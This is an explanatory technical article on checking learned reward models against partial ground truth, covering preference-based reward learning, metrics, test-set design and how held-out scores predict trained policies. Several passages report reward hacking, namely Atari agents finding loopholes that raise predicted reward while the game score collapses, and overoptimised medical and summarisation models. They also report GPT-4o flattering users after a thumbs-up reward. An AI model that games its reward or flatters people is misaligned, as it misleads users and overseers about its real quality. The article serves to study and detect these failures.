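# Checking a learned reward model against partial ground truth before relying on it

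## What a learned reward is and why it needs checking

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. For most things people want from an AI system, such as a helpful answer or a clean table, nobody can write an exact rule, so engineers fit a function, called a reward model, to human judgements and use its output as the reward.

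A reward model is an approximation, and training against it favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake. The problem is older than learned rewards. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how researchers in the 2010s trained translation and summarisation systems to maximise formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. Some of those systems produced text that scored extremely well but wasn't fluent.

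In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. When staff compared answers to the same problem, that reward tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting. This comparison needs only pairs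 of answers and their scores, so someone could have made it before training if they had thought to look for creature words.

The true goal generally can't be measured directly, but people know the right score on some tasks. For example, a simulator may record the score, a maths problem may have a known answer, or a doctor may have graded a few hundred responses. These known scores are partial ground truth, and engineers can compare a reward model's scores with them before relying on the model for other tasks.

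### States, actions and returns

At each step of a task the system is in a state (everything relevant about its situation), takes an action, and receives a reward. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in each state. Training changes the policy. Its aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards along the way with later ones counting for less:

$$G_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

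Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what happens when the policy acts, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

A language model that answers a single question fits the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the model receives one reward at the end. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the special case with one step and no discounting. Longer tasks that involve tools require the full sum of rewards again.

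### Learning the reward from people

One source of a reward is demonstrations. Engineers record an expert doing the task and search for a reward under which the expert's behaviour makes sense, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the maximum-entropy version. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$, a whole sequence of states and actions, with probability

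$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\hat R(\tau))}{Z}$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward along the trajectory and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting the model means adjusting $\hat R$ until the recorded trajectories become likely. The difficulty is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. An expert who always walks to place A gives no evidence about whether B or C would be the next choice.

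The other main source is pairwise preferences, which ask less of people: they need only recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and a robot simulator, and asked which clip was better. An average answer took three to five seconds. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

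$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$, and each sum is the learned reward totalled over a clip. If the totals are 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the formula predicts that people choose the first 88% of the time. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts $\hat R$ to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice people made. In the example, that penalty is 0.13 if the rater picks the first clip and 2.13 otherwise.

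People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. A reward learned from comparisons therefore has no natural zero, and checking whether its values match the true reward's is the wrong test.

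### What training does with the score

With a reward model in hand, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes the high scorers more likely. For language models the usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat R(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one: it is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over the responses the new policy writes. Suppose training has made some response $e^2$ times (about 7.4 times) likelier than it was, and the weight $\beta$ is 0.1. That response then pays a penalty of 0.2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for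 the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the resulting distance from the original policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Only the order of the scores matters, so the reward's scale has no effect.

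### True, learned and gold reward

The true reward, $R$, is the score the designers would give with full knowledge. The learned reward, $\hat R$, is the reward model's output. When the true reward is unknown or too hard to obtain, researchers often substitute a gold reward, a scorer they trust more than the model under test. In these experiments, the policy trains on the learned reward, and researchers use the separate gold reward to evaluate the result.

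Regret puts a number on the cost of using $\hat R$ in place of $R$. Let $\pi^*_R$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ the best policy for the learned one. Then

$$\text{regret} = G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})$$

Both terms use the true reward, so a reward model can be wrong in many places and still have zero regret, as long as its errors don't change which policy is best.

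In practice, training rarely reaches the best policy for either reward, so what happens along the way also matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this pattern in both reinforcement learning and selection among samples.

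In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini marking each response against a list of criteria. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the trained model improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's marks, however, were at or near their peak when training ended. When they used a more accurate marker, the HealthBench score kept improving until the end of training.

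### Training a policy and watching it

The oldest check on a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The method is appealing because designers care about behaviour, but it can reject a good reward or pass a bad one.

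An agent can score poorly because its reward model is poor or because it failed to maximise a sound one. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) plotted learned against true reward in nine games, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, to separate these causes. The points fall on a straight line if the learned reward is well aligned. Reward models trained on simulated preferences passed this test in most games. The researchers note that in Private Eye, even an agent with access to the game's real reward struggles to beat imitation of a human player, so a low score there is weak evidence against a learned reward.

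Training can also stall when a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The gradient is then close to zero, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly. The proof covers simplified policies with one adjustable number per response, and experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the result. Someone who watched only the early part of such a run could discard a reward model that ranks everything correctly.

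A bad reward model looks good when the policy never reaches the states it scores wrongly. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach three places, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C; say the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The reward model correctly ranks A first but swaps the other two, giving C a score of 2 and B a score of 1.

| Place | True reward | Learned reward |
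|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

A policy trained on the learned reward goes to A and earns a true reward of 3, the highest available. Regret is zero, so the learned reward passes. If a door then closes and makes A unreachable, the best policy for the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice, even though B is open, and regret rises to 1. No amount of training in the original setting would have exposed this mistake. Comparing the learned and true rewards pair by pair does expose it, because the model orders A–B and A–C correctly but gets B–C wrong.

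Learned rewards fail similarly in experiments. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes small gridworlds where policies trained on the true and the learned reward earned almost identical returns. In a suitably changed world, though, the learned reward would lead a policy to earn nothing.

The check is weakest when the observed policy was trained together with the reward. Gleave and colleagues tested two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, in a maze where a point must get around a wall. The original policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the paths the original policies took and poor elsewhere.

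McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that the learned reward can be worse when the first policy behaves better. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training the first policy for longer between rounds of preference collection raised its return but lowered the return of new policies trained from scratch on the frozen reward. They suspect that the comparisons came to consist almost entirely of good running, so the reward model had little data on the poor movements every new policy begins with. They did not see this effect in their small tabular environments.

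A serious version of the check therefore freezes the reward model and trains a new policy on it. Ibarz and colleagues did this with their best reward models, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Freezing the reward model would still miss the A, B, C error, because a new policy also walks to A. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test "only has predictive power on transitions visited during testing".

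### Where partial ground truth comes from

Simulators and games compute their own reward. Christiano and colleagues used it to build a synthetic rater that always prefers the clip with the higher reward, so they knew exactly which reward their model should recover. A game's score may still differ from what people want. Ibarz and colleagues found that the human rater for Montezuma's Revenge penalised the character's death, which did not lower the score.

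A program can check some answers by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) checks answers this way on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The true reward is 1 if the chosen letter is correct. A deliberately flawed reward instead gives credit for the letter given in a hint, whenever the question contains one. The two rewards are identical on questions without hints, so a check that used only those questions would find perfect agreement.

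When no program can mark the answer, a gold model can be used instead. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices, because enough human labels would have cost too much. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies, none of which took part in training. Such a panel can miss the same flaws as the reward under test. The judges preferred the trained policy when they used the training reward's list of criteria, but judges without the list preferred the original model.

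Expert labels are the last resort and often the best, but they are slow to collect and experts disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's members with human graders in medicine and science and measured agreement of 79.4 to 81.3 macro-F1 (out of 100). Human graders agree with one another about as well, so the researchers treat the panel as a stronger reference but don't call it the truth.

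### The order of checks

Costs differ enormously, and a reward model that fails a cheap check needs no expensive one. From cheapest to dearest, once some ground truth is in hand:

1. Score the reward model on held-out tasks with known answers. This takes one pass of the model per response.
2. Measure its distance from a known reward, where one exists, with a method such as EPIC, which compares two reward functions without training a policy. In a toy task, a rough EPIC estimate took Gleave and colleagues 17 seconds.
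3. Optimise against it lightly with best-of-n and score the winners with the true or gold reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports such a test with up to 2,048 samples per prompt, in which quality fell off much faster under ROUGE than under learned reward models.
4. Freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and track the true or gold reward throughout the run.
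5. Repeat the comparison in changed surroundings and on harder tasks, wherever someone can still establish the right answer.

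## Choosing test tasks and scoring the reward model on them

The check that takes the least work is scoring a reward model on held-out tasks. Most of that work goes into the test set, because a score of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts and responses produced it.

### Keeping the test set out of training

A reward model can score well from memory on test items it has already seen. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes how this happens. Items from one source can end up in both the training and test sets, for instance when two comparisons about the same prompt are split between them. A search for identical strings can miss near-duplicates. A team can also fit the model to a held-out set without training on it, by testing on it repeatedly and keeping whichever version scores best. Splitting the data by prompt, so that all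 comparisons about a prompt stay together, prevents the first of these problems.

Even a little leakage can matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes pretraining dozens of language models on text containing varying numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. According to the fitted scaling law, one copy is enough to lower the test-set loss below the minimum achievable with clean data. The experiment used ordinary language models, but many reward models are built from language models and may recognise a solution they have memorised.

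New prompts are the safest remedy for leakage. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025) from unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots, and checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark is also harder by design, so the drop doesn't measure leakage alone. Any fixed test set becomes less reliable once its contents enter training corpora. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the usual defences, including hidden answers, regularly regenerated problems, and "canary strings", unique markers that let developers filter a test out of their training data.

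Cut-offs also need to be set on data that the classifier was not trained on. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise a robot's success, using ten demonstrations for each group of tasks. They had no other data, so they set the cut-off on the same demonstrations and got 0.9. Almost no new attempts passed it, so they had to lower it to 0.5.

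### Prompts and responses

Test prompts should resemble those of the planned training run. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much this matters by training ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. With best-of-n optimisation on maths prompts, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the resulting regret, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. Matching the category did not help with reinforcement learning, perhaps because different kinds of prompt influence one another during training.

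Test prompts should also vary in wording. Each item in *RMGAP* (2026) pairs four responses with twelve prompts, which ask for four styles in three wordings each. If a reward model ranks the responses differently for two wordings of the same request, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

The wrong answers in a test should contain the kinds of mistakes that models really make. Some benchmarks make a bad response by damaging a good one, and a reward model can then learn to spot the damage. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead took prompts from benchmarks with checkable answers and had four language models write 32 responses to each. They dropped most prompts that a model nearly always got right or wrong.

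The evidence is mixed on whether to draw every test response from the policy that will be trained. Wen and colleagues built test sets from one model's responses at a time. The set written by the policy's own starting model gave the best forecast under reinforcement learning and the worst under best-of-n. The quality of the responses mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most informative comparisons were between a top response and a middling one, since training moves the policy towards the top. A mix of policies, including some stronger than the one about to be trained, covers more of the range from middling to top.

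Extra responses per prompt are also useful. With the total number of responses fixed, Wen and colleagues generally learned more from adding responses to each prompt than from adding prompts. This advantage shrank as the set grew, and it shrank faster when they counted the comparisons an annotator would have to make. But a set with only two responses per prompt can't show how a reward model chooses among many, so some prompts need more.

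### Labels and the habits of judges

Wrong labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the reward model's own mistakes, a model with true accuracy $a$ will score

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Wrong labels can also raise a reward model's score if it learned from the same annotators, because it may share their mistakes.

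Frick and colleagues spread the noise over 6,120 people, who cast 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Malik and colleagues labelled factual accuracy with two language models and kept a response only if both gave the same verdict. This removes many errors but probably also removes borderline cases, leaving an easier test than the reward model will face in use.

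If a gold judge has a bias, such as favoring long answers, a reward model with the same bias will look accurate. Programs that check answers avoid this problem, but they count a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question as correct even when the reasoning is nonsense.

Running an obviously too-simple scorer on the test tasks is an easy safeguard. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that prefers the more verbose response. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, it averaged 46%, so preferring verbosity doesn't help overall. On programming problems, however, it scored 31%. Reversing its choices would give about 69%, which is higher than all but one of the fifteen reward models and language-model judges they list. A reward model could therefore do well on those programming pairs just by preferring shorter answers.

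### Scores for a ranking

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher learned reward. Guessing gives 50%. Most RewardBench 2 tasks require the model to pick the one right response among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and makes it easier to tell a weak model from one that is guessing.

Kendall's correlation counts the same pairs on a different scale. If $C$ pairs are in the right order, $D$ are in the wrong order, and there are no ties,

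$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

which equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Spearman's correlation looks at how far each response has moved from its true rank. With $n$ responses and $d_i$ as the number of places response $i$ has moved,

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Because the rank differences are squared, one item that moves many places lowers the coefficient more than many items that move a few places each, even if the total distance is the same. Both coefficients ignore the size of the gaps between scores, even though the spread of the scores affects how fast a policy learns.

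Pearson's correlation does use the gaps. It measures how closely the points fall on a straight line when the learned reward $\hat R$ is plotted against the true reward $R$:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R, R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}\,\sigma_R}$$

The covariance in the numerator is the average product of the two rewards' deviations from their means, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Adding a constant to the learned reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the Pearson correlation, which suits a quantity with no natural zero. However, a few responses with extreme scores can dominate the result. Pearson also needs a true score for each response, which preference labels don't provide.

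Best-of-k selection directly tests the reward model's choice of response. It runs best-of-n sampling with $k$ responses and records the true reward of the one the reward model scores highest. The average over many draws should rise with $k$, because a larger draw is more likely to contain a good response. It falls if larger draws also bring in more responses that fool the reward model.

### One misplaced response out of twenty

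Suppose a reward model scores 20 responses to a prompt, ranking the worst one first and the other 19 in the correct order. Best-of-20 returns the worst response, yet only 19 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order, all of them involving that response. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 171/190, or 90%, and Kendall's correlation is 0.80. Spearman's correlation is 0.71, because the worst response is 19 places off and each of the others is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 380.

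A second model might also get 19 pairs wrong, but harmlessly. It reverses the order of the bottom six responses, which gets 15 pairs wrong, and swaps four pairs of adjacent responses higher up, but still ranks the best response first.

| Score | Worst response on top | Errors lower down |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Kendall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-20 returns | the worst response | the best response |

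The fault in the first model shows up less often in smaller draws. A random draw of $k$ responses contains the misplaced one with probability $k/20$, so best-of-2 returns it 10% of the time and best-of-10 returns it 50% of the time. A team that tests only pairs will therefore underestimate the problem it faces when it trains hard against the reward.

Real reward models show similar gaps between the scores. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists results on a benchmark of responses to videos. R1-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward differ by 1.4 points on pairwise accuracy (68.4% and 67.0%) but by 8.2 points on picking the best response (44.8% and 36.6%). Skywork-VL-Reward orders 74.4% of pairs correctly, six points more than R1-Reward, but picks the best response only 1.9 points more often.

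Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest loss possible at a given accuracy or correlation. If one of 20 candidate responses is excellent and the other nineteen are nearly worthless, swapping the top two loses almost all the value, even though pairwise accuracy is still 99.5%. A Pearson correlation of 0.9, computed over all prompts together, is compatible with a loss of any size when there are fifteen or more candidates per prompt. These are worst cases over all possible scorers, and Viola shows that random errors do far less damage.

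Viola favours a score from robotics called the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. Like Pearson, it needs true scores. For each response, the violation is the largest true gap among its pairs that the reward model orders wrongly, and the MMRV is the average over all responses. If the 20 responses above are evenly spaced in quality from 0 to 1, the MMRV is 0.55 for the first model and 0.08 for the second.

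### Within a prompt and across prompts

A correlation over a whole test set reflects both how well the reward model predicts which prompts tend to get good responses and how well it ranks responses to the same prompt. For example, suppose an easy prompt has three responses with true scores of 8, 9 and 10, and a hard prompt has three with true scores of 1, 2 and 3. If a reward model gives the easy prompt's responses 10, 9 and 8 and the hard prompt's 3, 2 and 1, it reverses the order within each prompt. The correlation within each prompt is −1, but the correlation over all six responses is 0.90.

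*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) identifies this mixture as the reason a judge with decent overall agreement can be poor at choosing among responses. Viola found an example in published data, where a rule-based checker for web agents correlates at 0.93 with the true outcomes, but a scorer that knew only each task's average success rate would do at least as well.

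Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so only their order within that prompt matters. Much of reinforcement learning works similarly. GRPO, as Yang and colleagues describe it, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt before updating the policy. If a reward model scores every response to one prompt ten points too high, the subtraction removes the error. A low correlation across prompts can therefore be harmless, and training on comparisons within prompts does little to improve it.

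Viola compared average within-prompt correlation with pooled correlation on the reward models in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, where the task is to choose among 32 responses. The within-prompt average ranked the reward models by the quality of their choices more accurately than the pooled correlation did (Kendall 0.82 against 0.64), although Viola had not planned that comparison in advance. How scores compare across prompts matters for other uses, such as discarding every response below a fixed score or comparing two policies by their average reward. A reward model can rank the policies correctly on every task and still give the worst one the highest average.

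### Calibration and success detectors

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often people prefer that response. For example, people should prefer a response in about 88% of the pairs where the model gives it an 88% probability. Expected calibration error groups the predictions by probability and averages the gap between the predicted and observed shares. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so an 88% prediction has a squared error of 0.014 when it is right and 0.774 when it is wrong.

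A well-calibrated reward model isn't necessarily useful. If the responses in each pair are in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but can't choose between them. Doubling every score would ruin a model's calibration but leave every best-of-n choice unchanged. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error barely correlated with regret.

RewardBench 2 includes a more practical test of the gaps between scores. One of its prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise training may push the policy to prefer one right answer, such as "red", over the others as strongly as it pushes the policy away from a wrong answer, such as "brown".

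Some reward models only classify attempts as successes or failures. Plain accuracy is a poor score for them when one outcome is rare. Viola cites John Finley's experimental tornado forecasts of 1884, which were 96.6% correct. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of reported successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the detector reported. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $Q$ as $2PQ/(P+Q)$. Low precision is more dangerous in training than low recall because every false success rewards the policy for failing, while low recall mostly slows learning.

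Wang and colleagues measured precision and recall on about 10,000 robot attempts in each of four groups of simulated tasks. The results differed between groups in ways that an average would have hidden. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the general vision-language model Qwen3-VL reached 90.6% precision and 91.8% recall. On tasks with new goals, its precision fell to 61.1% and its recall to 24.5%, so about four in ten of its reported successes were failures. The precision of Robometer, a reward model built for robots, fell from 94.3% to 27.5%.

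Precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. A detector that catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures has a precision of 95% if half of all attempts succeed. If only one in twenty succeeds, as may happen early in training, the same detector's precision drops to 49%.

### How far off the score could be

A test set is a sample, so its score comes with a margin of error. Suppose a reward model orders 340 of 400 pairs correctly. That is 85%, and if the pairs are independent, the 95% margin is

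$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points either way. Pairs that share a prompt are usually not independent, because a model that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. Let $m$ be the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between being right on one pair and being right on another from the same prompt. The margin then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.38 and the margin is 4.8 points. Those 400 pairs carry about as much information as 211 independent ones.

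When two reward models are scored on the same pairs, the difference in their scores depends only on the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Say a rival gets 328 of the 400 pairs right. The first model gets 40 pairs right that the rival gets wrong, and the rival gets 28 right that the first model gets wrong. The difference is 3 points with a margin of about 4, even if the pairs are independent, so the test doesn't show which model is better. Published rankings often depend on differences of this size. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, and a score of 42% there has a margin of nearly 8 points.

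The true reward may be an estimate. Viola examined a robot benchmark in which each success rate came from fifty trials. The automatic scorer had chosen the best policy on every task, but after allowing for chance in both the trials and the scorer's runs, the data could guarantee only that its choices were within 30 points of the best. Guaranteeing that they were within five points would take about a thousand trials for each policy on each task.

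When a check finds no failures, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. If failures occur at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. After 300 responses with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run that samples 100,000 responses would produce about 1,000 failures and reward whichever of them score well. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 responses with no failures. Even then, the limit applies only to the kind of responses tested, and training changes what the policy writes.

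### Judging a finished attempt and giving credit along the way

A reward model's test score can also be accurate for one use of the reward but not for another. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Some were reward models made for robotics and others were general vision-language models. Annotators marked when each part of a task was complete, and the reference score fell if the robot undid its work. Four test suites separate real success from the cues that usually come with it.

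| Suite | What the video contains | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The right motion with no result, such as wiping with an empty gripper | A lower score than for an attempt that works |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The wrong object, place or order | A lower score than for an attempt that follows the instruction |
| Persistence/Reversal | A completed part that comes undone | A drop in the score at that moment |
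| Visibility | A camera view that leaves out the decisive moment | No judgement, or less confidence |

Many evaluators judged finished attempts well. Across 28 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. Among the top tenth of attempts by final score from the robotics model RoboReward, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% in a random selection.

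The evaluators did much worse at step-by-step credit. The researchers compared moments one second apart and checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the right direction. RoboReward, which was very good at filtering, detected only 4% of the drops in task progress. It has only five grades, and its score stayed the same at 73% of the steps. VLAC-Cut was the best of the robotics models at detecting drops from a single camera, with an F1 of 0.27, but it gave half of the failed attempts in the first two suites a final score as high as a typical success. Flora-Rewarder, another robotics model, did so for 3% of them, or one attempt out of 34.

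RoboReward would therefore be a reasonable tool for choosing which recordings to keep but a poor source of reward at every step. A single leaderboard score would hide that difference, and value-order correlation, a common metric in this field, can be high for a model that scores individual steps poorly. It measures whether scores rise with time in successful videos, so a score based only on elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000. RoboReward gets 0.81, among the highest of the robotics models, but has the worst F1 for falls. Because progress rises at 90% of the steps in the benchmark, always predicting a rise also beats half of the 18 single-camera robotics models on the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls.

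The figures for work that comes undone are less certain. Robometer caught 55% of those 66 falls, but they all come from seven attempts, so the effective sample is small.

The fourth suite revealed that none of the evaluators had a way to report that the camera didn't show enough. In 22 videos with no view of the task, six of the seven general models still labeled 55% to 99% of the steps as progress when asked to compare two frames. The prompt made them choose between forward and backward, so the result may reflect the lack of a third option more than the models' visual ability. A training run that used these outputs as its reward would still reward those steps.

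## How well held-out scores predict the trained policy

Malik and colleagues scored about 160 reward models on RewardBench 2 in roughly 30 GPU-hours. Training a policy against one reward model took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. A team would therefore prefer to pick its reward model from held-out scores alone. Several groups have tested whether this works by training policies on reward models they had already scored. Held-out scores predict best-of-n results fairly well. For reinforcement learning, they identify broken reward models but often rank the decent ones in the wrong order.

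### Best-of-n

The flipped-label experiments of Wen and colleagues give the most controlled measurement. Their ten reward models and their policy all started from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Using each reward model as gold for the other nine gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they measured accuracy on RewardBench, then optimised the policy on the same benchmark's prompts and computed how much of the possible improvement the learned reward delivered:

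$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\hat R}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_R) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_{\hat R}$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies optimised for the learned and the gold reward with identical settings. If optimising for the gold reward raises $J$ from 2 to 6 and optimising for the learned reward raises it from 2 to 5, the share is 0.75.

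For best-of-n, accuracy and the share of gain had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 and a Kendall correlation of 0.66. The Kendall correlation means that, given two of the reward models, the more accurate one produced the better result about 83% of the time.

Malik and colleagues found a similar relationship among 113 much more varied reward models. They took 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven benchmarks covering maths, code, factual recall and instruction following. Each reward model then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The average score of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. The factuality section of RewardBench 2 was the best single predictor, and the maths section predicted maths and coding results especially well.

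This works only if the candidate responses differ in quality. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models as generators, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that it hardly mattered which one was chosen, and results on the benchmarks stopped correlating with one another.

Best-of-n is an easy case for a held-out score to predict because, much like the held-out test, it uses the reward model only to rank responses from an unchanged policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but that no similar guarantee holds for reinforcement learning.

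### Reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues repeated their comparison using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. The Spearman correlation fell to 0.61 and the Kendall correlation to 0.47, so the more accurate of two reward models produced the better policy in about 73% of pairs. Choosing the most accurate of the nine reward models would typically have given about the second-best policy.

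The correlation with PPO results dropped steadily further as GPT-4o reworded more of the test prompts, while the correlation with best-of-n results changed less. The choice of metric mattered little by comparison. With five responses per prompt, every metric except calibration error had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.69 with the PPO results, compared with 0.64 for plain accuracy on two responses.

Reward models with similar accuracy also behaved differently under heavier optimisation. With one gold reward, increasing n in best-of-n sampling caused almost no drop in the gold score, but with another, the score fell for nearly every learned reward. A formula that treats the reward model's errors as independent random noise predicts the same curve for both cases, and some of the results were far from that curve.

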